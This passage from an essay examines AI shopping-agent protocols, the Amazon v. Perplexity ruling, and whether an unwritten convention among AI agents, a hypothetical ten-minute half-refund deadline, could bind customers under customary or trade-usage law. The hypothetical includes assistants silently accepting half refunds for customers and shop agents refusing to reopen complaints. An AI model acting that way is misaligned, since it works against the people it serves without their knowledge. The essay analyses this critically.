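The last step is part of an extension that Charles (2026), whose company makes software for the protocol, describes in *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11*. Charles also explains that the agent gives each company a different identifier for the customer, so companies can't use these identifiers to connect her accounts.

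Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but an agent that skips Poppy's sign-in gets no token. The company controls the orders and the server, so it can make following its rules a condition of access. It also decides which agents to admit.

Reported adoption has been fast. Lane's *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms* (2026) says the protocol went through four drafts in a month. Version 1.0 followed in mid-November, with more than 100 design partners. PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum, reports Sierra's announcement that every Shopify store now publishes the file automatically and that Meta's Muse looks for it first on every site it visits. But when PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores and the financial company Mercury, all four still served version 0.4. An agent built only for 1.0 can't use those files, so the number of shops with a file is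 a poor measure of how many agents can use it.

Companies are hedging between protocols. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, noted that Stripe and Shopify already supported a rival protocol run by Visa. Within three days, Visa and OpenAI had joined Poppy as design partners. As of 11 October, the lists of partners did not include Anthropic, Google or Amazon. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026) predicts that some of the protocols will merge or fade, while PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner.

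### What a shop or customer loses without them

A shop that supports none of these protocols can still sell to agents, since most of the agent orders Forter counted in late November did not use one at checkout. But an agent that has to click through web pages works more slowly and may fail where a direct connection would succeed. If an assistant prefers shops it can connect to directly, a shop without a protocol loses sales even if it never refuses an agent.

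Supporting several protocols costs money too. According to AP2's website, if every payment company and large retailer built its own system, merchants would have to pay for many separate connections, which would burden small merchants most. A customer's preferred agent might then work with only some shops and payment methods. These costs are real, though Google has an interest in the argument. *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* says that merchants' adoption of UCP clearly benefits Google, although the protocol is open to all.

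A customer without an agent can still use the shop's website, so the protocols do not yet shut her out. A customer with an agent may lose more. Without a protocol like Poppy, she has to give the agent her password and full access, but with one, she has to use an agent that the shop admits. Someone who runs her own agent at home could find that shops recognise only agents from a few large companies.

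Neely (2026) argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that default settings are another source of control, because most customers will accept the recommended permissions and the default effectively becomes the standard. In the sample file in Poppy's specification, a single permission covers exchanges, returns and changes to bookings, so a customer who grants it to let her agent return a jacket also lets the agent move her appointment. Neely also warns that whoever sees sessions across many businesses learns patterns of demand that no single business can see. Separate identifiers do not prevent this, since the company that runs the customer's agent sees all of her sessions.

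### What the protocols leave to the agents

Engineers at Google, OpenAI, Sierra and the other companies chose the messages and permissions, and Meta decided that Muse should look for Poppy first. None of the rules described so far arose among agents, so the evidence from naming games doesn't explain why these protocols exist or which of them spread.

Agents have more freedom inside the conversation. Poppy lets a customer's agent and a shop's agent exchange free text and structured data, and requires each side to disclose whether a person or an AI is speaking. But the agents still have to work out who proposes a refund first, how large an opening offer should be, what evidence of a fault is enough, and how long to wait before treating silence as consent. If both support several protocols, they also have to agree on one, which is a coordination game much like choosing a letter.

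The ten-minute deadline in the refund case could arise here. Poppy's approval step would require the customer to approve the half refund herself if the shop treated closing a complaint as a serious action, but if the shop treated it as routine, her agent could accept under the permission she had already given.

A habit of this kind might later become part of a protocol. Poppy lets industries add extensions, and a developer writing one for refunds would probably look at what agents already do. If most of them wait ten minutes, ten minutes is an obvious default, and a platform could then publish it for every shop it hosts. People would then have written the deadline into a rule, but they could truthfully say that they had only recorded existing practice. Robots.txt similarly began on a mailing list and later became a standard, although people negotiated its rules from the beginning.

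### Why a better protocol can lose

Lock-in occurs when each user would lose more by leaving a common practice than by staying with it, even if a better one exists. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how it can arise when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Small early advantages can then determine which technology becomes dominant.

Suppose two protocols compete. Protocol A has 60 users and a merit of 10, and protocol B has 20 users and a merit of 14. Each user adds 0.2 to a protocol's value because the others can deal with one more party.

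- A is worth 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22.
- B is worth 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 18.

Although B is the better design, a newcomer would get a value of 22.2 from joining A and 18.2 from joining B, so she joins A and widens the gap. If A keeps its 60 users, B needs more than 40 to beat it, because at 40 users B's value is 14 + 0.2 × 40 = 22, the same as A's.

Existing users are stuck in the same way. If one shop switches from A to B alone, the value it gets drops from 22 to 18.2. If ten shops switch together, A has 50 users, B has 30, and both are worth 20. If an eleventh joins them, B is worth 20.2 and A 19.8, so the rest have a reason to follow. If all 80 users were on B, each would get 30, compared with 26 if all were on A. No shop wants to be among the first ten to switch, even though every shop would gain if they all did.

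A platform can solve this problem because it decides for many shops at once. If one company hosted 11 of the shops on A, it could switch them all overnight and tip the market to B. Shopify's automatic files work this way, since merchants do not have to do anything. Such a platform has the kind of influence that the best-connected agents had in the simulations by Passaro and colleagues. It could also use that influence to establish the worse protocol if it had its own reasons to prefer that one.

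Users can also escape lock-in by supporting both protocols. A shop on A that adds B can deal with 20 more parties, worth 0.2 × 20 = 4, so it should add B if running a second system costs less than 4. Large companies such as Stripe can easily afford this, while a small shop may have to use whatever its platform supports. For now, the overlapping memberships suggest that commerce protocols are much less locked in than robots.txt, whose would-be successors mostly have to work within it.

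### Amazon v. Perplexity

Protocols are designed for companies that want to let agents in on some terms. Amazon did not want to admit Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity with a built-in Assistant that can shop for its user. The public dispute dates to November 2025, according to Campbell (2026) in *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law.

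To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or beyond what it was authorized to access, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. In March 2026 a federal district court found strong evidence for Amazon and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, the court found that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization, which implies that the customers' permission was not enough.

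Perplexity appealed to the Ninth Circuit, arguing that its computers had never entered Amazon's servers and that any intent to enter the password-protected pages belonged to the user, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges had trouble finding the right comparison. At the hearing, one suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. Another said that the law was "not really built" to consider AI.

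The court decided the appeal on the technical details of how Comet works, which Rijo (2026) describes in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. The browser runs on the customer's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser would. The Assistant sends screenshots of what the browser displays to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers.

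On 4 August 2026 a panel of three judges cancelled the order. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), they concluded that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court took accessing a computer to mean entering it, and read the statute as applying to persons, not software tools. The California claim failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court also thought a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

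Amazon had relied on an earlier Ninth Circuit decision against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social media accounts in one place. Power had its users' permission but continued to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, and the court held it liable. However, Power connected to Facebook from its own computers and switched internet addresses when Facebook blocked them. Rijo reports that the panel did not think the leading cases on either side fully matched this one.

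Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported in August. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit continues in the district court because the appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims and could not have an order while the case continues.

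The EFF, a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity's reading of the law, welcomed the decision as technically sensible. But the decision held only that Perplexity was not the one entering, not that a customer's permission overrides a shop's ban. A court might well decide differently about an agent that runs its browser on its maker's servers, because then the maker's computers would contact the shop. The law could therefore treat two assistants doing the same errand for the same customer differently because of where the browser runs.

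Amazon can still write rules into its terms of service and block agents by technical means, as it was doing in late November. The ruling may leave customers more exposed to those terms. If the customer is the one who enters, she is the one who breaks a term forbidding agents, whether or not she has read it. Amazon could then close her account without going to court.

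## What customary law requires before a practice binds

Unlike Amazon's terms of service, the ten-minute deadline is unwritten, so a shop that wanted a court to hold the customer to it would have to argue that the practice itself had become binding. Courts have long heard such arguments about English village customs, trade usages and the conduct of states, and each field has its own tests. The tests differ most on whether people must believe a practice is binding before it becomes so.

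### Customs of an English town or manor

English judges used to enforce local customs that departed from the general law. In Kent, for instance, the custom of gavelkind divided a dead owner's land among all his sons, while elsewhere the eldest inherited everything. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone listed seven properties that a local custom needed to be binding in the *Analysis and Contents of Vol. 1* of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England*.

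| Requirement | What it meant | The ten-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Immemorial | People had followed it since before 1189 | Fails, since it is months old |
| Continued | Nobody had ended the right, even if people had not used it for some years | Passes until a software update changes the agents' habits |
| Peaceable | People had gone along with it without dispute | Doubtful, since customers who discover it complain |
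| Reasonable | It did not leave one side at the mercy of the other | Doubtful |
| Certain | A court could tell exactly what it required | Passes, since the logs record the time |
| Compulsory | People had to comply whether or not they felt like it | Passes if agents never reopen a complaint |
| Consistent | It did not contradict another custom or a statute | Fails wherever consumer law gives the buyer longer |

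Judges normally presumed that a custom was old enough if witnesses could remember it and nobody proved that it had begun too late. In 1872, a man who had blocked a footpath with a refreshment stall lost his case because he relied on the custom of a hiring fair that a fourteenth-century statute had created. Chest of Books' *Customs And Usages*, from an old encyclopedia, explains that "immemorial" came to mean only that a usage had lasted long enough to suggest that people had adopted it as a rule. Even under that looser definition, a few months would hardly be long enough.

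The *Commentaries* illustrate reasonableness with cattle on common land. A custom that nobody may graze animals there before 3 October is good, but one that nobody may do so until the lord of the manor has put in his own animals is bad, because he might never put any in. The refund deadline has a similar flaw if the shop's agent decides when to log a fault, because logging it starts the customer's ten minutes.

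A local custom must belong to a particular place, and an online marketplace does not qualify as one, so a shop could not rely on such a custom. The individual requirements are still useful because courts and legislators have kept some of them and dropped others.

### Why secret or forced use did not count

Roman lawyers held that long use gave someone a right only if the use was without force, secrecy or permission. English judges applied the same test to claims of a right of way over a neighbour's field and to villagers' claims of a right to play games on a green. In a 1999 case about a village green, Lord Hoffmann explained that each of the three exclusions gives a reason why nobody could expect the landowner to resist. An owner who has never seen the walkers has no chance to stop them, so his silence does not show that he accepts them.

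International lawyers reason the same way about governments. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body that restates international law, says in its commentary on custom that other states must know of a practice before it can help form a rule, so confidential conduct does not count until someone reveals it.

The deadline is secret in this sense if it exists only as a pattern in messages between programs. A shop might reply that nothing was hidden, since the customer could have read her assistant's log. That reply is fair if she received a clear notice, such as "this complaint closes in ten minutes", but poor if she would have had to compare thousands of other people's complaints to discover the deadline.

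The test of force is harder to apply. Shops do not threaten anyone, but a customer who protests and still gets only half her money has not acquiesced. Blackstone's requirement that a custom be compulsory does not help the shop, because he meant that a custom had to impose a duty. In his example, villagers have a custom if they must all pay towards a bridge, but not if each pays what they like. People could accept such a duty freely, and he also required that they had done so peaceably.

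### Usage of trade

American commercial law requires much less. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that the states have adopted with some changes. Section 1-303 of New York's version (New York State Senate, *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade*, 2014) defines a usage of trade as a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade follow so regularly "as to justify an expectation that it will be observed" in the transaction in question.

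A trade usage can give a word an unexpected meaning or add a term that the contract lacks. Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, cites an English case in which a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200, and an American one in which 49.5% protein satisfied a contract for at least 50%. The official comments, as LegalFix reproduces them, abandon the "ancient English tests" and recognise new usages that "the great majority of decent dealers" follow. According to the same comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, usages also displace general rules of law that apply only when the parties have no understanding of their own. A court can still refuse to enforce an unconscionable usage, but it presumes that a practice the trade accepts is reasonable.

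Section 1-303 contains four limits that matter for the customer with the kettle:

- The shop must prove the usage as a fact.
- The usage must belong to a trade in which she is engaged, or be one of which she is or should be aware.
- If the usage and the express terms of the sale cannot reasonably stand together, the express terms prevail.
- The shop must warn her before the hearing that it will offer evidence of the usage, so that it doesn't take her by surprise.

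Courts have disagreed about when a usage contradicts a contract. Farnsworth describes a New York case in which a petrol station's franchise contract let either side end it on 90 days' notice. The court refused to hear evidence that oil companies customarily renewed such contracts unless the station had broken them. In a federal appeals case, a buyer had agreed to take at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year. Because the contract did not cover a fall in prices, the court let the buyer show that the fertiliser industry treated such figures as projections. If the kettle shop promises "a full refund for faulty goods", the New York approach would probably keep the half-refund practice out of the contract. Under the federal court's approach, the shop could argue that its promise did not specify how quickly a customer must reply.

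The UN convention on international sales (CISG) covers most sales of goods between businesses in different member countries. It excludes ordinary consumer purchases, so it would not apply to the customer's kettle, but it could apply to a café chain's import of 500 kettles. Under Article 9(2), unless the parties agree otherwise, a usage becomes part of their contract if they knew or ought to have known of it and it is "widely known to, and regularly observed by" parties to similar contracts in that international trade.

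The convention presumes that the parties agreed to the usage, so the usage can bind a business that had never heard of it. Praštalo, in *Reimagining usages of international trade in the era of artificial intelligence (AI)*, calls this presumption a legal fiction. Under Serbian law, by contrast, a usage that conflicts with the default rules of the law of obligations applies only if the parties have expressly chosen it.

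Deadlines for complaints have already caused trouble under the CISG, which requires a buyer to report defects within a "reasonable time". Gillette's *The Law Merchant in the Modern Age* criticises German courts for applying their strict domestic practice to this international standard. In 1997 a court in Lucerne noted that German authors tended towards eight days, while American law might accept several months, and settled on one month as a compromise. Ten minutes is far shorter than any of these periods. Agents can read a message faster than purchasing managers, and a supplier could cite that speed to defend the deadline, but an agent cannot report a cracked kettle until somebody opens the box.

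### General practice accepted as law

Customary international law has the most demanding test of belief. The leading case is *North Sea Continental Shelf*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1969. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with Germany along a line equally distant from the nearest coasts. Germany had not ratified the 1958 treaty that contained this method, so the other two argued that the method had become customary law and bound Germany anyway.

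The court disagreed by eleven votes to six. It accepted that a custom can form quickly if the practice is "both extensive and virtually uniform" and includes the states whose interests it specially affects. But states must also act in the belief that the law requires them to, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. Frequent repetition is not enough, since governments follow many rules of ceremony out of courtesy. The court also discounted much of the evidence because over half of the states that had used the method were, or soon became, parties to the treaty. They were presumably applying the treaty, so their conduct did not show that they recognised a duty outside it.

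In 2018 the International Law Commission restated the law on identifying custom in sixteen conclusions. A general practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not have lasted for any particular time. *Opinio juris* requires separate evidence. A state's failure to object can count as acceptance only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction. The practice must be mainly that of states, and companies' conduct does not count by itself.

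Customary international law depends on the practice of states, so shops and their agents can't create it, however many complaints they close. If the customs offices of many countries used agents to settle disputes over parcels, the offices' conduct would be state practice, but there would still have to be evidence that those countries believed the law required it.

The same two-part test has influenced commercial law. Cafaggi (2022), in *Custom and law in transnational commercial contracts*, gives practice plus belief as the conventional definition of a customary rule, and points out that the CISG omits belief from its test for trade usages. English courts still require belief. Praštalo quotes Lord Justice Slade, who distinguished what traders habitually do "as a matter of grace" from what they do because the other side has a legal right to demand it. If a shop's AI agents close complaints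 after ten minutes, but its staff reopen any complaint when a customer telephones, the deadline would probably fail this test, because the shop's own behaviour would suggest that the deadline is a convenience.

### How a belief can come before the rule

*Opinio juris* appears circular because it requires states to believe that the law already demands a practice. The first states to believe this are mistaken, since no such law exists yet. Praštalo, drawing on the English commercial lawyer Roy Goode, points out that a correct belief adds nothing, because the practice already binds, while a mistaken belief turns an ordinary habit into law.

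Legislators can avoid the problem by not requiring a belief that the usage is binding, as in the CISG and the Uniform Commercial Code. Goode objected that a court then can't tell a binding usage from habit, courtesy or convenience. He proposed requiring a weaker belief instead, that the trading community regards the usage as bearing on its members' commitments to one another. The test in the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, is similarly whether people in the parties' situation would consider the usage "generally applicable". Traders can hold either belief without being wrong about the law.

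The philosopher John Finnis replaced the belief about existing law with a judgement about what would be desirable. On his account, states may think that a common rule would be good in some area, and that a particular practice would be suitable if others accepted it. Their shared acceptance then makes it a rule. The law of the seabed fits this description. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf off the American coast, although no settled rule supported him. Other governments made similar claims instead of protesting, and within about fifteen years the right was generally accepted.

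Zdybel's *Customary rules versus designed rules* describes a mechanism that requires no belief about law. In his model, two agents start out uncertain about each other's preferences. One goes to some trouble to help the other and waits to see whether the other does the same next time. If it does, both expect the cooperation to continue, and after a limited number of trials their expectations stop changing. Cafaggi also treats the belief in custom as largely a matter of expectations, and compares it to Bicchieri's account of social norms.

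Finnis's answer explains the Truman case better than the others because it does not require anyone to begin with a mistake. But it does require a claim that others can see and reject, and nobody has made one for the ten-minute deadline. If shops announced the deadline publicly and consumer groups did not object for years, the acceptance might be real. But people would then be making the custom, and the agents would only have suggested its content.

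### Whether a million copies are a million participants

A million shopping assistants may all run on one model. In a hypothetical market, 90% of assistants run on the same model and always accept a ten-minute deadline, while only half of the others do. Overall, 95% of assistants accept it (0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50%). A judge who saw only that total would find an almost universal practice, even though assistants built on other models are evenly split.

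Counting every copy of a model separately is defensible. The test in the Uniform Commercial Code is whether people follow a practice regularly, not whether they thought of it independently. A thousand shops that use the same printed form still make a thousand contracts, and each owner could have bought a different form. Copies of a model also act for different customers, who risk their own money and may be able to choose another assistant.

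The case against is that courts look for wide observance because it is some evidence that a practice works for those who follow it. Each of many separate traders could have noticed a problem and done something else, whereas copies of a model would mostly miss the same problem. In *North Sea*, a treaty explained why its members used the equidistance method. Similarly, a common model or protocol may explain why agents use the deadline, without showing that anyone accepts it as a duty.

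Counting principals would be better than counting copies, but it would still include customers who have never looked at their assistant's settings and so have not chosen the practice. A court could ask whether the practice also holds among assistants from different makers, and whether customers who learn of it keep it. It could also give special weight to the people who bear the loss (the customers, in the refund case), as the International Court did with specially affected states.

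### Whose belief could supply opinio juris

States and companies do not have minds, so international lawyers infer a state's belief from outward evidence such as diplomatic protests, court decisions and official statements. An AI agent may well write "the complaint has lapsed under standard practice" when it refuses to reopen a case, though a sceptic would attribute that sentence to the many similar ones in the model's training data. If outward evidence is enough for a government, a consistent pattern of agents citing the deadline and penalising those that ignore it should count for something even though software produced it.

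The better objection is that a shopping assistant has authority to buy a kettle and perhaps to settle a complaint, but not to declare what the law requires of all customers. A foreign minister's statement counts because she can speak for her state on questions of law. Even if the law attributes the assistant's act to the customer, one accepted refund would show only that the customer settled one complaint.

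The belief could instead come from the companies that make or use the agents. A retailer might review the practice, tell its staff that the deadline is binding and follow it even when doing so costs money. That would be good evidence of what the retailer believes, but not of what its customers believe, and a belief held only by the side that benefits is a claim rather than a shared understanding. Shared belief is much more plausible when agents buy and sell between businesses, because each firm sometimes gains from the practice and sometimes loses.

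### What a customer ought to have known

Most disputes over the refund deadline would probably depend on whether the buyer knew about it. The Uniform Commercial Code treats people in a trade as knowing its usages, even when they don't. Farnsworth cites a case in which a court held a fabric buyer to a trade association's definition of "first quality", although the buyer was not a member and had not heard of the definition. The rule gives newcomers a reason to learn the language of their trade. But courts have rarely held outsiders to a trade's usage, and a person who buys one kettle is an outsider.

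Agents could make hidden practices easier to discover, since AI, as Praštalo observes, can find patterns that people would generally overlook. Praštalo proposes an AI system in which traders would record the practices they use. The software would show how widely each practice had spread, and a person could confirm or reject its finding. Critics complain that courts often accept a usage on little evidence, and such records might improve on it.

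If any assistant can find the deadline in a second, a shop can argue that a customer who uses one ought to have known about it. But a pattern that people generally overlook is, almost by definition, not widely known. The test is also what the customer knew or should have known when she made the contract, not what a search of the logs turned up after the dispute. Praštalo gives the example of a party that discovers a favourable usage only after signing. Under rules that ignore knowledge, the usage could still bind the other side, who had never heard of it either. A shop with good software could search for such usages systematically and bring up only the ones that helped it.

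On a sensible reading, the test would be what a person in the customer's position could find out with reasonable effort. A wholesaler whose agents handle thousands of orders can study their logs, and it might be fair to require that. A household customer can be expected to read a clear warning, but not to work out a market's conventions from how its agents behave.

Under these tests, a convention among AI purchasing agents could become a usage of trade between businesses if several independent firms followed it and their managers could have learned of it. The convention would easily be regular and precise enough, and its existence would be easy to prove. It should normally not bind a consumer, who would not know of it, and it would fail the English test wherever nobody regarded it as more than a convenience. Its recent origin would matter only under the old law of local custom.

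### Harmful ways for a usage to arise

A practice can meet the test of regular observance and still be bad. Gillette describes five ways a usage may arise, and the refund deadline could have arisen in any of them.

| Origin | How it works | How it could produce the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | A monopolist or cartel imposes it, and others comply because resisting alone would cost them more | The largest shops' agents refuse any other procedure |
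| Coordination | Traders need one rule and do not much mind which | Agents need some deadline, and ten minutes catches on |
| Repeated bargaining | Traders negotiate the point until they always get the same result, then stop discussing it | Assistants and shops' agents haggle over many complaints and keep ending at half |
| Signalling | Traders do favours to show that they are good partners | Shops' agents offer quick money to keep their ratings high |
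| A self-interested author | Someone publishes a rule that suits them, and others adopt it for convenience | A platform sets ten minutes as the default |

The usual argument for enforcing custom is that the practice already reflects both sides' interests, but only an origin in bargaining supports that argument. Gillette nevertheless thinks that every origin except market power tends to produce fairly efficient practices. He recognises that signalling is awkward for courts, because traders who do a favour often don't intend to create a right. He also recognises that an association's rules may serve whoever wrote them. During the drafting of the CISG, Chinese delegates proposed that only "reasonable" usages should bind. The proposal failed, so Article 9(2) has no reasonableness test that could exclude a usage created by a cartel. The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for commercial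 contracts, do excuse parties from a usage when applying it would be unreasonable.

Gillette also argues that courts may be right to enforce an outdated usage, because bargaining for a new rule can cost the parties more than keeping the old one. This argument is weaker for agents. If two programs can negotiate a different deadline in a second, bargaining costs no longer explain why they keep a bad one. The disadvantage of being the only shop with a different procedure might explain it, but that is closer to the market power Gillette would not protect.

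He expects good usages to develop most easily under six conditions: similar interests, someone to publicise the rule, repeated dealings, conduct that others can observe, a way for newcomers to learn, and penalties for those who break the rule. Agents readily meet the conditions of repeated dealings and observable conduct, and ratings could serve as penalties. The refund case fits the condition of similar interests poorly, since the customer loses every pound the shop keeps.

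In Gillette's account, judges who don't know a trade make fewer mistakes with a usage that depends on a yes-or-no fact, such as whether someone sent a confirmation letter, than with one that requires expert judgement. He finds that courts applying the CISG have mostly accepted usages that are easy to check. A ten-minute deadline would be easy to check too, because a timestamp shows whether the customer was late. Another risk is therefore that a court could be too willing to accept the deadline. Judges would still have to decide its scope without help from the timestamp, for example whether a practice that agents developed for £5 phone cables also applies to a £900 oven.

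### Custom compared with deliberate design

Zdybel's model gives a more formal reason to distrust customs that affect outsiders. People who help form a custom can refuse to cooperate with anything that harms them, so the result tends to benefit them all, though the party with the better fallback may get more. Outsiders lack this protection. In his example, a group of landowners' custom for disposing of waste pollutes the neighbouring communities. A customer is in the neighbours' position if she has no assistant or her assistant doesn't pursue her interests. International law exempts a state from a custom if it objects openly and persistently while the custom is forming, but a customer can't object to a practice she doesn't know about.

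The model also predicts that customs will be simple. Suppose that two agents face *N* kinds of problem, all equally common, and take turns at random to need help. Help works only if both make an effort, which costs each of them *c* and is worth *g* to the one in need. An agent values a payoff in the next period at δ times the same payoff today. It will help with a given kind of problem only if it believes that the other will return the favour with a probability above

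*p* = ((1 − δ) / δ) × 2*Nc* / (*g* − 2*c*)

If *c* is 1, *g* is 6 and δ is 0.99, the threshold is about 5% when there are ten kinds of problem and 51% when there are 100. With 200, even certainty would not be enough, because each kind comes up too rarely for the benefits to outweigh the initial effort. People therefore do better with a few broad rules. Zdybel mentions the ranchers and farmers of Shasta County, California, whose norm made the owner of stray cattle pay for the damage however careful he had been.

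Agents that dealt with one another much more often could sustain more complicated customs. If they met 100 times as often, δ would increase to about 0.9999 per meeting, and the largest workable number of kinds of problem would rise from 198 to about 19,900. This extends Zdybel's formula beyond the cases he discusses, and it assumes that the agents can tell that many kinds apart. If it holds, agents might develop so many stable practices that no customer could learn them all, with separate deadlines for kettles, cables and ovens, for weekdays and weekends, and for customers who have complained before.

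Rules designed in advance don't face this limit, because each agent only has to decide whether the whole set is worth following. With the same numbers, an agent will follow a rulebook that requires effort in half of all cases if the agent benefits from the effort in at least 34% of those cases and expects the other agent to follow the rulebook too. The number of kinds makes no difference. A legislature can therefore write detailed rules, and can shift a loss from customers to shops even though shops would never have let such a custom develop.

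The same feature protects bad rules. Because agents can't reject one part without undermining the rest, Zdybel concludes that a designer can slip in terms that favour a particular group, or make mistakes that nobody corrects, as long as the whole remains better than nothing. This applies to platforms as well as parliaments. A small shop that depends on a platform for checkout, delivery and payments would probably keep using those services even if the platform added a refund deadline that the shop and its customers both disliked.

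## How courts could enforce terms that agents have made standard

A shop that can't prove its ten-minute deadline is a usage of trade still has other arguments. It can say the customer's assistant accepted the half refund for her, or that she and the shop have always settled complaints this way. If a closed complaint leads to an injury, the shop can say its agents were as careful as everyone else's. And if the terms of sale send disputes to arbitration, a court may never examine the deadline. A judge could accept any of these arguments without deciding that the practice is law.

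### When an agent's act counts as its principal's

Attribution means legally treating an agent's act as the act of its principal. The main US statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The drafters commented that the intent a contract requires comes from programming and using the machine. E-SIGN, a federal statute that also applies in New York, has a similar rule for agents whose actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

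Section 14 removes only the objection that no human took part. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms of the deal, and the section doesn't settle whether an agent went beyond what its principal allowed. English law has the same gap. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, an AI agent's contract is binding only if the agent acts within its actual authority or its apparent authority, which is what the principal has led others to believe the agent may do. A customer who grants one broad permission for returns, like the one in Poppy's sample file, may have given her assistant apparent authority to settle for half.

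In the refund case, a lot depends on what the assistant did during the ten minutes. If it replied "accepted", the shop can treat that reply as the customer's. If it sent nothing, the shop has no act to attribute to her and needs some other reason to treat silence as consent.

UETA lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent undo the transaction if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must report it promptly, return what she received and not have benefited from it. No contract can take this right away. But the right covers only errors by individuals, so it would help a customer who typed the wrong thing to a shop's agent, but not one whose own assistant agreed too readily to the shop's terms. For errors by software, the drafters mostly relied on the general law of mistake.

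An agent's statements can also be attributed to the shop that uses it. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* describes how Air Canada, sued over wrong information from its chatbot, argued that the bot was legally distinct from the airline and had to answer for itself. The tribunal disagreed and treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website. The same argument would probably fail for a shop whose agent promised a full refund.

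Desai (2026) argues that ordinary software engineering, especially the division of work between clients and servers, can address several worries about AI agents, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a server could refuse any settlement that the customer has not approved. But someone has to think of that limit first, and a shop or customer who has never noticed the deadline has no reason to set a limit.

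### The model law and unexpected results

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can choose to enact. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to a person using whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, the action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

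According to UNCITRAL's official guide, article 7 of the Model Law only identifies the person behind an action, and other law determines the legal consequences. The Model Law also covers the performance of contracts. The guide's example is an automated system that rejects an insurance claim, which is similar to an agent that refuses a refund. The parties can agree on a procedure for attributing actions, and that procedure can come from the rules of a platform they have both joined. A marketplace's rules could therefore determine which party an agent's silence is attributed to.

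Article 8, which countries may leave out, gives the customer a possible defence. The shop can't rely on her assistant's action if two conditions hold:

- She could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it.

An agents' convention could gain force here without meeting any test for custom. The guide lists trade usages and the parties' own practices among the factors that bear on what someone could reasonably have expected. When only a few assistants accept half refunds after ten minutes, a customer can plausibly say the result was unexpected. Once nearly all do, the shop will reply that anyone who uses an assistant should expect it. That weakens the customer's defence, even though no court has held that the practice binds her.

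Consumer law limits the enforcement of such terms. The Model Law doesn't override other rules on the use of automated systems, including those that protect consumers. Under article 10, a party can't excuse a breach of the law merely because it used such a system.

### What the programmer knew in Quoine v. B2C2

Sometimes a court has to decide what a party knew, and attribution does not answer that. In the best-known case about software, from Singapore, B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies automatically on an exchange run by Quoine. B2C2's programmer had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one unit of ether, another cryptocurrency.

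In 2017 Quoine failed to update some of its systems, so its own program could no longer fetch outside prices or place new orders. As other offers ran out, the exchange placed orders for two customers to buy ether at the best available price, which was now B2C2's fallback. Thirteen trades went through at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) held that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades, since its own terms made a filled order irreversible. Quoine relied on a clause that let it cancel trades made at aberrant prices, but it had merely uploaded that clause to its website in a document about risks. The court held that users needed a reasonable way to know that the terms had changed.

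Quoine also argued that the two buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 must have known. A program has no knowledge in the legal sense, so the majority considered the programmer's knowledge instead. *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025) explains that the question was what he knew or ought to have known from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. B2C2 could have lost if he had designed the software to exploit other traders' mistakes, or had later learned of a mistake and let the software run to profit from it. The majority found no evidence of either, and also thought that the buyers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract.

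Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the trades be undone because he thought any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would at once have seen a fundamental computer failure. He did not want the law of mistake to stop applying just because both sides had left their trading to machines.

### When nobody wrote the rule

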